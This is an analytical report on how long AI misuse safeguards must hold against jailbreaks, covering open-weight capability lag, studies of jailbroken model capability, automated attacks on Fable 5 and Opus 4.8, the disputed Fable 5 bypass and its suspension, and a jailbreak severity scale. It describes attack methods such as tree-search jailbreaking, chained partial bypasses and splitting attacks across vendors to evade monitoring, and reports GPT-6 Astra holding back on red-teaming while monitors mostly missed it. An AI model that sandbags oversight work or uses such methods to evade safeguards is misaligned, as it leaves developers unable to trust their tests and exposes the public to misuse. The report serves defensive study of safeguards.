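Estimates seem to show that the lag is growing for general capabilities but shrinking for hacking. Epoch's estimate of the average general lag rose from three months to four. AISI's estimate of the hacking lag fell from 6–10 months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

The rise in the general lag is weak evidence of a trend. One average covers almost three years and the other covers five months, and a one-month change is smaller than the effect of Epoch's 5% rule. The comparison in points is no more reliable, because Epoch revises old scores as new results come in. In the October 2025 data, o3 scored nearly 6 points below GPT-5, but by May 2026 the gap was less than 3.

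The starting date also affects the trend, because open-weight models appear to be catching up if the comparison starts in December 2024 but falling behind if it starts in January 2025. In yaroslavvb's series, the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 came out, and then fell to between two and three and a half months. A month after V3, DeepSeek released the much stronger R1, which matched OpenAI's o1-preview with a lag of 4.3 months. The threshold method finds that the gap was smallest around that time and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks.

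The fall in the lag that AISI found is better evidence because AISI measured both periods, although its newer range rests on only two models. AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Less than three months after GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 had repeated much of the jump in the ability to build attacks. Epoch's later figure of six to seven months doesn't show that the lag has grown again, because it comes from a different index.

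The hacking lag can shrink while the general lag stays the same. Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. Its hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected, and its scores on tests of building attacks more than doubled. An open-weight developer can therefore catch up quickly in one skill without training a larger model. Most likely, the hacking lag has shortened since 2025 and the general lag has not clearly changed. For the general lag, Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, adds a September 2026 figure of about seven months, based on a test that uses photos of furniture assembly. "What lengthens and shortens the lead" covers the causes, including distillation and delayed releases of weights.

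### What else open weights give an attacker

The lag compares the models' full capabilities. For their capability tests, CAISI and UK AISI used versions of the closed US models that ordinary customers can't get, with the surrounding safeguards switched off. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that is five months behind than from a closed model that blocks most hacking requests.

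Open-weight models refuse some requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking questions, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks but complied after being asked a few more times. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

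All these figures describe attackers who only write prompts. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is, because anyone with the weights can also remove the model's refusals. Vonk puts the price of doing this to GLM-5.3 at about $1,200.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, one full-length attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

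The price of one Opus attempt would buy about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a cheap model has a 2% chance of success per attempt and the attempts are independent, 71 attempts give a 76% chance of at least one success. Independence is a generous assumption, since a model that stalls at a certain step will often stall there again. But where success depends partly on luck, as with many jailbreaks, a low price can make up for some of the lag.

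Whatever the size of the gap, small groups can also mount serious attacks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to study repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the underlying flaws and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It did this for six Firefox releases.

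Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that matching Mythos Preview matters as much as many people feared. More than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, he saw little public evidence of unusual harm, and he argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have sped up existing trouble without causing a disaster. He has become more nervous about this view since a wave of serious flaws came to light in October, but he largely stands by it. He notes that a working attack is only one stage of a crime. In the Firefox case, the criminal still has to get victims to visit the page. Harm could therefore spread as soon as open-weight models close a capability gap, but it may come later or stay limited.

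### Skill at breaking safeguards

None of these estimates measures how well open-weight models break other AI systems' safeguards. The hacking tests target browsers and company networks, and the general indexes consist largely of mathematics, science and programming. Panfilov and colleagues found that jailbreaking ability is linked more to subjects such as psychology than to science, so an open-weight model could be seven months behind at attacking networks and much closer at jailbreaking, or the reverse. The ECI gap also can't be used with their capability-gap curve, because they fitted the curve to scores on a different test.

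The estimate of four to seven months is extrapolated from hacking, and no one has measured the lag directly. A developer or government institute could do so by attacking one well-protected product with every leading model of the past year, open-weight and closed, using the same method and budget and with refusals removed from all of them. The lag would be the time between the first closed model to reach a given success rate and the first open-weight model to do so. Outsiders can't run the closed half of the test because only developers can supply closed models without refusals.

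## Using released models against their own safeguards

From release day, attackers can rent the new model and try to use it against its own safeguards. They get less than its full help, so release probably reduces the developer's lead without ending it. There is little public evidence of outsiders doing this. The two closest cases are from June 2026. In one, weaker open-weight models wrote the attacks. In the other, as far as news reports show, the attacker was a person with help from an older model.

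### What release gives an attacker

Renting a leading model is cheap. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. A session in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $30.

On the capability-gap curve of Panfilov and colleagues, the predicted success rate against a target that scores 0.85 rises from 35% to 67% when the attacker switches from an open-weight model that scores 0.70 to one that matches the target. Releasing the target model could therefore nearly double the attacker's success rate. But the curve describes attacker models that don't refuse and targets without classifiers, while a product like Fable 5 has both refusals and classifiers.

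Anvil's success against hacking safeguards is more recent evidence that a Claude model can break the safeguards on Claude models if it cooperates. An outsider has to evade Anthropic's monitoring and persuade the attacking model to help, but Anthropic doesn't, because it controls both the attacker and the target.

### What the attacker still needs

This works only if the rented model does not refuse. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models with safety training refuse to act as attackers, so research of this kind depends on finding one that complies.

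Fable 5 also has classifiers that look for jailbreak attempts and dangerous subjects. An attacker who triggers them gets an answer from Opus 4.8, and so is again using a weaker model than the target. Public jailbreaks may not get around these safeguards. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

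It is less clear how well the classifiers cover requests to write jailbreaks. Anthropic's published list of hacking uses that the classifiers should block includes malware, break-ins and attacks on industrial equipment. It doesn't mention attacks on AI models' safeguards, but it gives examples and may not be complete. If the classifiers don't cover requests for jailbreaks, only the model's own refusals would block them.

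The attacker also has to avoid losing their account to monitoring. Searching for a jailbreak takes many attempts, and if the attacker uses a model against itself, the company running it can see those attempts being both drafted and tested. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's platform. One purpose is to catch attacks spread over many requests that can each look harmless. Anthropic aims to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to find that it can step in before anyone uses them at scale.

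An attacker whose model doesn't refuse and whose account isn't at risk of being closed still lacks some of the developer's tools, such as access to the target's hidden reasoning and a model trained specifically to attack. But customers can test draft attacks on a public product for as long as their accounts stay open, and such testing alone made ordinary GPT-5.5 a much better attacker.

### How these limits weaken

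Attack research often looks the same whether or not the person doing it is hostile. Anthropic makes this point about hacking, where legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation. The text of a request usually doesn't show either. The same is true of jailbreaking. Anthropic invites researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, so a customer who keeps probing the model may be doing what the company wants. A developer could limit such work to researchers it has vetted, but it would then lose everyone else's help. Models already assist with some attack research. *Claudini* (2026), for example, found that coding agents could improve existing attack algorithms, although those algorithms need the target's weights, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

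An attacker can also use one company's model against another's. The first company then sees someone drafting and revising messages, while the second sees only the finished messages, so neither sees the whole attack. The attacker can choose whichever leading model is most willing to help, so a company's strict safeguards protect it less if a rival with an equally capable model is lax. This works best when several companies have similarly capable models. Just after one company releases a much more capable model, every rival's model is weaker than the target, so an attacker who uses one is at a disadvantage.

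A partial bypass can help an attacker find a fuller one. Developers protect some subjects much better than others, as Davies's team found with biological misuse. An attacker might first get past a weakly protected refusal, such as a refusal to write manipulative messages, and then use the model's help to get past the safeguards on better protected subjects. The first bypass doesn't have to unlock anything dangerous, as long as it gets the model to help find the next one.

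This argument has limits, because each stage creates more traffic for the developer to notice, and even full help from the model may not be enough to break the best safeguards. But it does mean that a developer should not judge a jailbreak only by the harmful answers it produces directly. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks used in hacking partly allows for this, by letting a reviewer raise the rating of a jailbreak that creates a greater risk when combined with other known ones.

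### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak helps an attacker less if it makes the model worse at the attacker's task. Many jailbreaks disguise the request in a cipher or bury it in long instructions, so the model has to deal with the disguise as well as the task. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If the tax were high, an attacker who jailbroke a new model on release day could still get only the capability of an older one.

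In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found that jailbreaks reduce the performance of more capable models much less. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and gave them five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

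Much of the difference came from ciphers, which 19 of the jailbreaks used. Haiku often failed to decode the question, while the larger models could decode it and still answer. On four of the five tests, jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within a few points of Opus 4.5 without a jailbreak. Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 ten weeks before Opus 4.6, so on these tests the jailbreak set the attacker back by about one release. The comparison somewhat favors Opus 4.6, because only that model had the extra reasoning effort.

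The capability-gap curve shows why the size of the loss matters. Suppose a model that scores 0.85 attacks a target with the same score, and the jailbreak that makes it cooperate costs it part of that score:

| Loss from the jailbreak | Attacker's remaining score | Capability gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0 | 67% |
| 7.7% | 0.78 | −0.44 | 51% |
| 33.1% | 0.57 | −1.46 | 18% |
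| 40% | 0.51 | −1.69 | 14% |

The attacker could instead use the open-weight model that scores 0.70, which succeeds 35% of the time and doesn't need a jailbreak. The rented model is the better choice only if the jailbreak lowers its score by less than about 18%. A 7.7% loss is well under that limit, but 33.1% is well over it. The exact figures are only illustrative, because the curve and the jailbreak study used different tests.

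The 40% in the last row comes from a preliminary experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which Opus 4.6 worked through a longer task as an agent, with some of the same jailbreaks. That may be closer to what an attacker needs, since searching for a jailbreak means planning over many steps and learning from failures. The loss was also larger on multiple-choice tests that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the test that required the most and 12.0% on the one that required the least. So the loss for a model jailbroken to attack other models could be well above 7.7%, but nobody has measured it.

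Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so the averages apply to attackers who have already got past the safeguards and don't measure how easily they do so. The automated attack that UK AISI reported in February 2026 is the exception. It got between 92% and 100% of exchanges on a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2% of its ability. Versions of the attack that were better at getting past the classifier did not reduce the model's ability more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model less useful. That seems right for question answering but less certain for help with attacks.

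### The automated study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to hacking. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, published results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1. No model in the study attacked itself, because the attacking models were open-weight Qwen models that did not refuse requests, run on the institute's own machines.

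The table shows the success rates of the two methods Franco used on all three targets. In tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the rest based on the target's answers. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once, without feedback.

| Target | Attacking model | Tree search | One-shot persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-32B | 8.5% | 3.0% |
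| Fable 5 | Qwen3-32B | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | Qwen3.8-27B | 8.8% | 7.6% |

An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. Franco's original June version reported higher success rates for tree search, 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5, because it required only two of three judges to agree, and one of the three had confirmed nearly every case. Nobody has checked a large sample of the answers by hand.

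The results show that attackers can get some harmful answers out of the newest model without using that model for the attack. A 32-billion-parameter model that anyone can download got 393 harmful answers from Fable 5 by tree search alone. More than half of the successes against Fable 5 and 5.1 came in the first of three rounds, so extra rounds added less and less. A more capable attacker might have kept making progress, but the study didn't test one. The attacker used against Fable 5.1 was newer than the one used against Fable 5, but Franco doubts that this explains the difference in results, because a better attacker should have helped about equally with both methods, whereas success rose far more with persuasion than with tree search.

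The study also bears on whether Fable 5 would help someone write a jailbreak. About 725 of the requests concerned hacking, including a group that asked for help with jailbreaks and prompt injection. The two methods together got four harmful answers to these hacking requests from Fable 5. Three of those were about phishing or ransomware, so at most one helped with a jailbreak. At least against attackers of this strength, Fable 5 seldom gave the kind of help that the self-attack objection requires. It was much easier to get hacking help from the older Opus 4.8, which gave 134 harmful answers to the same requests.

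Some of Fable 5's advantage came from returning empty replies, which it did on 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded about equally often against both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. An attacker who found a way to keep Fable 5 answering might therefore succeed considerably more often than the 5.0% in the table. However, Franco did not model the monitoring and output filters of a finished product, which should lower the success rates.

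Monitoring does not seem to have stopped the study. Franco made about 66,000 attempts on Fable 5, many of them with several messages. Two series of attacks ended early, but Franco attributes one to a software fault and the other to its cost, not to a closed account. The requests went through a hosted gateway, which may have made it harder for Anthropic to connect them to one customer. A hostile group might have been stopped sooner, but keeping traffic for 30 days protects a model only if someone acts on what they find in it.

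### The disputed bypass of Fable 5

On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5's release, a prominent jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that the model's safeguards had been bypassed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described an attack with several cooperating agents and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Pliny also published what was supposedly the model's system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives it. Anthropic doesn't treat such a leak as a security risk and publishes system prompts itself.

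Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a long-standing weakness of language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. The company said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) nevertheless treated the restriction on cyberattacks as broken.

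The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't deny that the model was made to answer something it had first refused, which is a bypass in the ordinary sense. But it reserves the word "jailbreak" for something that gets past the classifiers and gives real help with a serious attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later sorted jailbreaks into three kinds: minor ones, which unblock only requests that the classifiers stop as a precaution; narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous task; and universal ones. It classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor, including the one from Amazon that had led the US government to impose export controls.

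Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and screenshots are not enough to test it. They may not show which model wrote an answer, because Opus 4.8 takes over when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5. The public had also been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days before Anthropic suspended access on 12 June, so the lack of a known universal jailbreak by 30 June does not show whether attackers could use the model against itself.

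The episode is weak evidence of a model defeating its own safeguards, whoever is right about the severity. An experienced person designed the attack, and neither Pliny's announcement nor the news reports credit Fable 5 with planning it. HEAL Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Jailbroken to Generate Stack Exploits*, a repost of another outlet's article, says that behind-the-scenes help from an already jailbroken Opus model made the task easier. If so, a weaker model from the same company assisted the attack on Fable 5.

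Developers should worry about attackers who have already jailbroken the previous model. On release day, these attackers can use that model, which is only one generation behind, to help them attack the new one without having to jailbreak the new one first. Against them, the developer's advantage at launch depends on how much better the new model and its safeguards are than the last ones.

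## How long safeguards have to hold

A safeguard against misuse only has to last until people can get the same help elsewhere without one. For a leading closed model, that takes about four to seven months, judging by how far open-weight models lag in hacking. If the developer tested the product at launch by attacking it with its best internal model, the test covers that whole period against attackers who have open-weight models, but only about the first two months against attackers who can freely use released models. Safeguards against prompt injection have to last as long as people use the agent.

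### A simple model

These figures come from a rough model, not from a published study. Let *i* be the internal lead and *L* the open-weight lag, both in months. Suppose that AI progress is steady, that the product is as capable as the best public model, and that the developer attacked it at launch with the newest model it had in-house. A closed model as strong as that attacker goes on sale *i* months later, and an open-weight model catches up *L* months after that. It follows that:

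- the developer's attacker stays ahead of released closed models for *i* months;
- it stays ahead of open-weight models for *i* + *L* months;
- the misuse safeguard matters most for *L* months, until an open-weight model matches the product.

"How far internal models run ahead of released ones" put the internal lead at one to four months, perhaps in the lower half of that range for ordinary releases. "How far open-weight models trail closed ones" put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. The table uses an internal lead of *i* = 2 months and an open-weight lag of *L* = 4 to 7 months, and shows how much the results depend on which model the developer attacks with.

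| Attacking model at launch | Ahead of released closed models for | Ahead of open-weight models for |
|---|---|---|
| The newest internal model | 2 months | 6 to 9 months |
| The model going on sale | No time | 4 to 7 months |
| A closed model released two months earlier | No time | 2 to 5 months |

Testing with the newest internal model gives the developer two months to spare against open-weight attackers. Against people who can freely use released models, there is a gap of *L* − *i*, or two to five months, when the safeguard still matters but attackers may have a better model than any the developer tested with. The safeguard doesn't necessarily fail then, but the launch test is no longer evidence that it has faced a stronger model than the attackers have.

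The developer can close the gap by repeating the test with newer internal models. If *i* is two months, it has to repeat the test every two months, which means once after launch if *L* is four months and three times if *L* is seven. Most attackers can't use released models freely, because they have to jailbreak them and avoid losing their accounts, so their position is somewhere between the two columns.

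Prompt injection differs from other misuse because its target is the deployed agent. Someone who wants help with malware can download a different model if the first is well defended, but someone who wants to steal a company's email has to hijack the agent that can read it. A new open-weight model helps them do that but doesn't replace the agent. If a company uses the same agent for a year, attackers with open-weight models overtake the models used in the launch test after six to nine months, which leaves them three to six months to attack. Attackers who can freely use released models have ten months. The developer therefore has to keep testing and repairing the agent for as long as customers run it.

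### Where the assumptions fail

Progress is uneven. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found that Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. If a rival's internal model had been two months ahead of public models on the old trend, the rival would have been about five months behind attackers once they could freely use a model like Mythos Preview.

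The model also assumes that the developer attacks with its newest AI system and that this system uses its full ability. The first assumption does not always hold, since Anthropic's automated test of Fable 5 used a version of the older Opus 4.7. The second became doubtful in November 2026, when *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on safety research, including red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. Eleven months earlier, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) had described systems that could hide their abilities when told to, but had found no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. If the attacking system holds back, the developer may overestimate the strength of its safeguards.

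People who want to misuse AI may not have to wait for open weights either, because they can use a closed model with poor safeguards. The research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Someone who needs only the capabilities of Gemini 3.1 Pro has little reason to attack Fable 5, so how long a company's safeguards remain useful depends partly on its least careful competitor.

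The period could also be longer than *L*. An open-weight model may match a closed one in general capability and still lack a particular dangerous skill. AISI cites early evidence that filtering a model's training data can keep it from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, though it is unclear how well this works in practice. If open-weight developers did this for biology, the biological safeguards on closed models would have to last longer.

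Finally, the model measures an attack only by the strength of the attacking AI. Davies says that each time defenders made progress, his team at AISI came up with more sophisticated attacks. A new method can break a safeguard on the day someone invents it, even if the developer's internal AI is still months ahead of the attackers'.

### How long experts need

AISI has measured how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak. In its best-known comparison, experts attacked two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known weakness got it to comply with 98% of requests. The second took more than seven hours and required a new, complex attack, which got it to comply with 89%. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems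 answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

The time varied just as widely between other pairs of models and requests:

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
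| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | About 5 hours |

Even the slowest of these attacks took about a working day to develop, while a misuse safeguard has to last for months. A safeguard therefore "holds" for four to seven months if few people have the skill and patience to break it in that time, and the developer can repair it before those who do can cause much harm. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

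The experts also had help that criminals lack. In its work with OpenAI, AISI received prototypes of the safeguards and model versions with some protections removed. It could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, and OpenAI switched off some defences so the team could test others separately. AISI hasn't named the models in its comparison, but if it had similar access to them, an outsider with the same skill would have needed more than seven hours. Davies calls time a rough measure.

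Two models are too few to establish a trend, but another fortyfold increase would raise seven hours to 280, or seven weeks of full-time work for one expert. Seven experts could do that work in a week.

Evidence on later models is harder to compare. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. This suggests progress since the seven-hour result, but the total combines many people's hours and mostly concerns hacking, where a partial success may already be useful. Anthropic still thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Automation may also make expert hours a poor guide to how long safeguards will hold. Anthropic's Anvil got past hacking safeguards within hours,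 although it had an insider's advantages.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government treated one reported bypass as a reason to take a leading model, Anthropic's Fable 5, off the market. Anthropic had released it on 9 June. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

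On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. This was separate from the disputed bypass Pliny the Liberator had announced the day before. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

By Anthropic's account, the researchers essentially asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

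On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take it down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Fortune (2026) relays a report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow.

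At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order under export control law that barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

A closed model had gone from worldwide use to none in under five hours. Four days later Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which nobody can withdraw. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on 25 June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. This is a real but minor case of attackers using a released model against its own safeguards, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals anyway.

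Anthropic and the government disagreed about how to judge the seriousness of the bypass. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos. By that standard, the danger was what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, which the company considered routine defensive work.

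The government had some reason for caution on the Friday. A technique that gets harmless help out of a model may also work on dangerous requests, and there had been little time to find out whether this one did. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the problem or paused access.

Anthropic's later tests supported its view of the severity. It found the same flaws using several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. For this skill, the safeguard could no longer delay attackers, because they could already get the help from older models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security firm head with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's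 report, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for almost three weeks. The Miami Herald reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing body, had already tested and approved the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

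The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99% and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But Anthropic says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The repair also made the product worse for ordinary users, because the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. False alarms were already a problem at launch, when SC Media reported a security veteran's complaint that even asking for secure code set off the safeguards. One such repair may be tolerable, but a developer that responds to every narrow bypass by blocking more requests could have a much less useful model by the time an open-weight rival arrives.

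### Scoring a jailbreak by what it adds

The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks require urgent action. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer scores four things:

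- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which the reviewer can raise but not lower. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is well known and easy to use.

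Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and attackers don't need the model to find it.

The scale therefore reflects the same idea as *L* in the simple model. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that unlocks a new hacking skill and reports it privately. The jailbreak scores high on capability gain but low on discoverability. If someone posts it online two months later, its total score rises. When an open-weight model offers the same skill a few months after that, the capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0. A developer can't assume an old jailbreak has become less dangerous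 without checking what else attackers can use.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would presumably score zero, because weaker models could do the same work. That seems right for the results in the report. But a demonstration may show only part of what a technique can do, so the reviewer has to test it on harder tasks before giving it a low score.

The scale compares a jailbreak with available tools, so a jailbreak of a well-protected model becomes less severe when a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The lower rating is accurate, because attackers gain less from the jailbreak. But if every company reasons this way, each can point to the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to fix its own.

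The scale is also a poor fit for prompt injection. An attacker who hijacks someone's agent gains access to that person's files and accounts, and the harm doesn't shrink once other models can do the same work.

### Repairs after launch

The original safeguards don't have to last for the whole period if the developer can replace them. For a closed model, a new classifier protects every user as soon as the developer installs it on its own servers. Software companies, by contrast, often have to publish a fix and wait for it to reach users' machines. Ament and colleagues exploited that delay in their Firefox attacks, the fastest of which took GLM-5.3 12 hours.

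Attackers also have less to study when a developer repairs a closed model, because they can test the new classifier only from outside and can't read its code to work out which weakness it fixes.

The developer still needs time to learn of an attack and train a defence. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, which is 9% to 16% of a window of four to seven months. Negotiations with the government probably took up part of that time, so a repair alone might be faster. But if Anthropic had kept the model online and taken 19 days to repair it, anyone who knew the technique could have used it during that time. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the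 clock.

### Time to prepare

A few months of protection are worth having if people use them to prepare for when it ends. Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls this window an "adaptation buffer", the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urged societies to reduce the harm from capabilities that spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

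Toner was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and requiring safeguards. She argued that such controls can work for the most advanced models, which always need enormous computing resources. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, so controls on it would have to cover more and more people and machines, becoming more intrusive and less effective. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

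Toner therefore favours limited delays, which give defenders time to act. Her suggestions for defending against hacking include helping operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, building the best models into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a major attack. AISI applies the same reasoning to safeguards, arguing that strong ones on the most capable models can delay cheap, widespread misuse even if they can't prevent all of it.

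In the simple model, a safeguard adds up to *L* months to the buffer. If a dangerous model went on sale without one, attackers could use the new capability immediately, and defenders would have only the internal lead and any earlier warning. Much of the internal lead may be useless to defenders outside the company, because they may not know the model exists.

The release of Mythos Preview is the best test of the idea so far. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. That is a lot to find in less than five months, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone has written a fix and users have installed it. This count therefore overstates how much safer people were when the weights of GLM-5.3 came out.

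Open-weight developers can also give defenders a little more time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent the two weeks before it released the weights on safety evaluations with vetted security partners. Two weeks' notice was useful, but it is short for an organisation that takes months to update its systems.

Some people argue that the buffer matters little because defenders can always use a newer model than attackers have. Toner thinks this can work in some cases, but only as one part of the preparation. The Firefox attacks support her caution, since giving Mozilla a better model does not protect users still waiting for the update.

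Toner also warned that the buffer could be too short, especially if several threats arrived at once or if a new technique suddenly made models that were already public much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 was close to the second case, because its gains in hacking came from further training of an existing base model. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can also train an open-weight model further, so a buffer can end without the release of a new base model as a warning.

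## What lengthens and shortens the lead

The lead, one to four months before release and four to seven months after it, can grow or shrink. Open-weight developers shorten it when they train on closed models' outputs or find cheaper ways to train, and competition shortens it by pushing companies to release early. Companies lengthen it by holding models back and spending more on computing power. Holding a model back also prevents outsiders from training on its outputs.

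### Distillation

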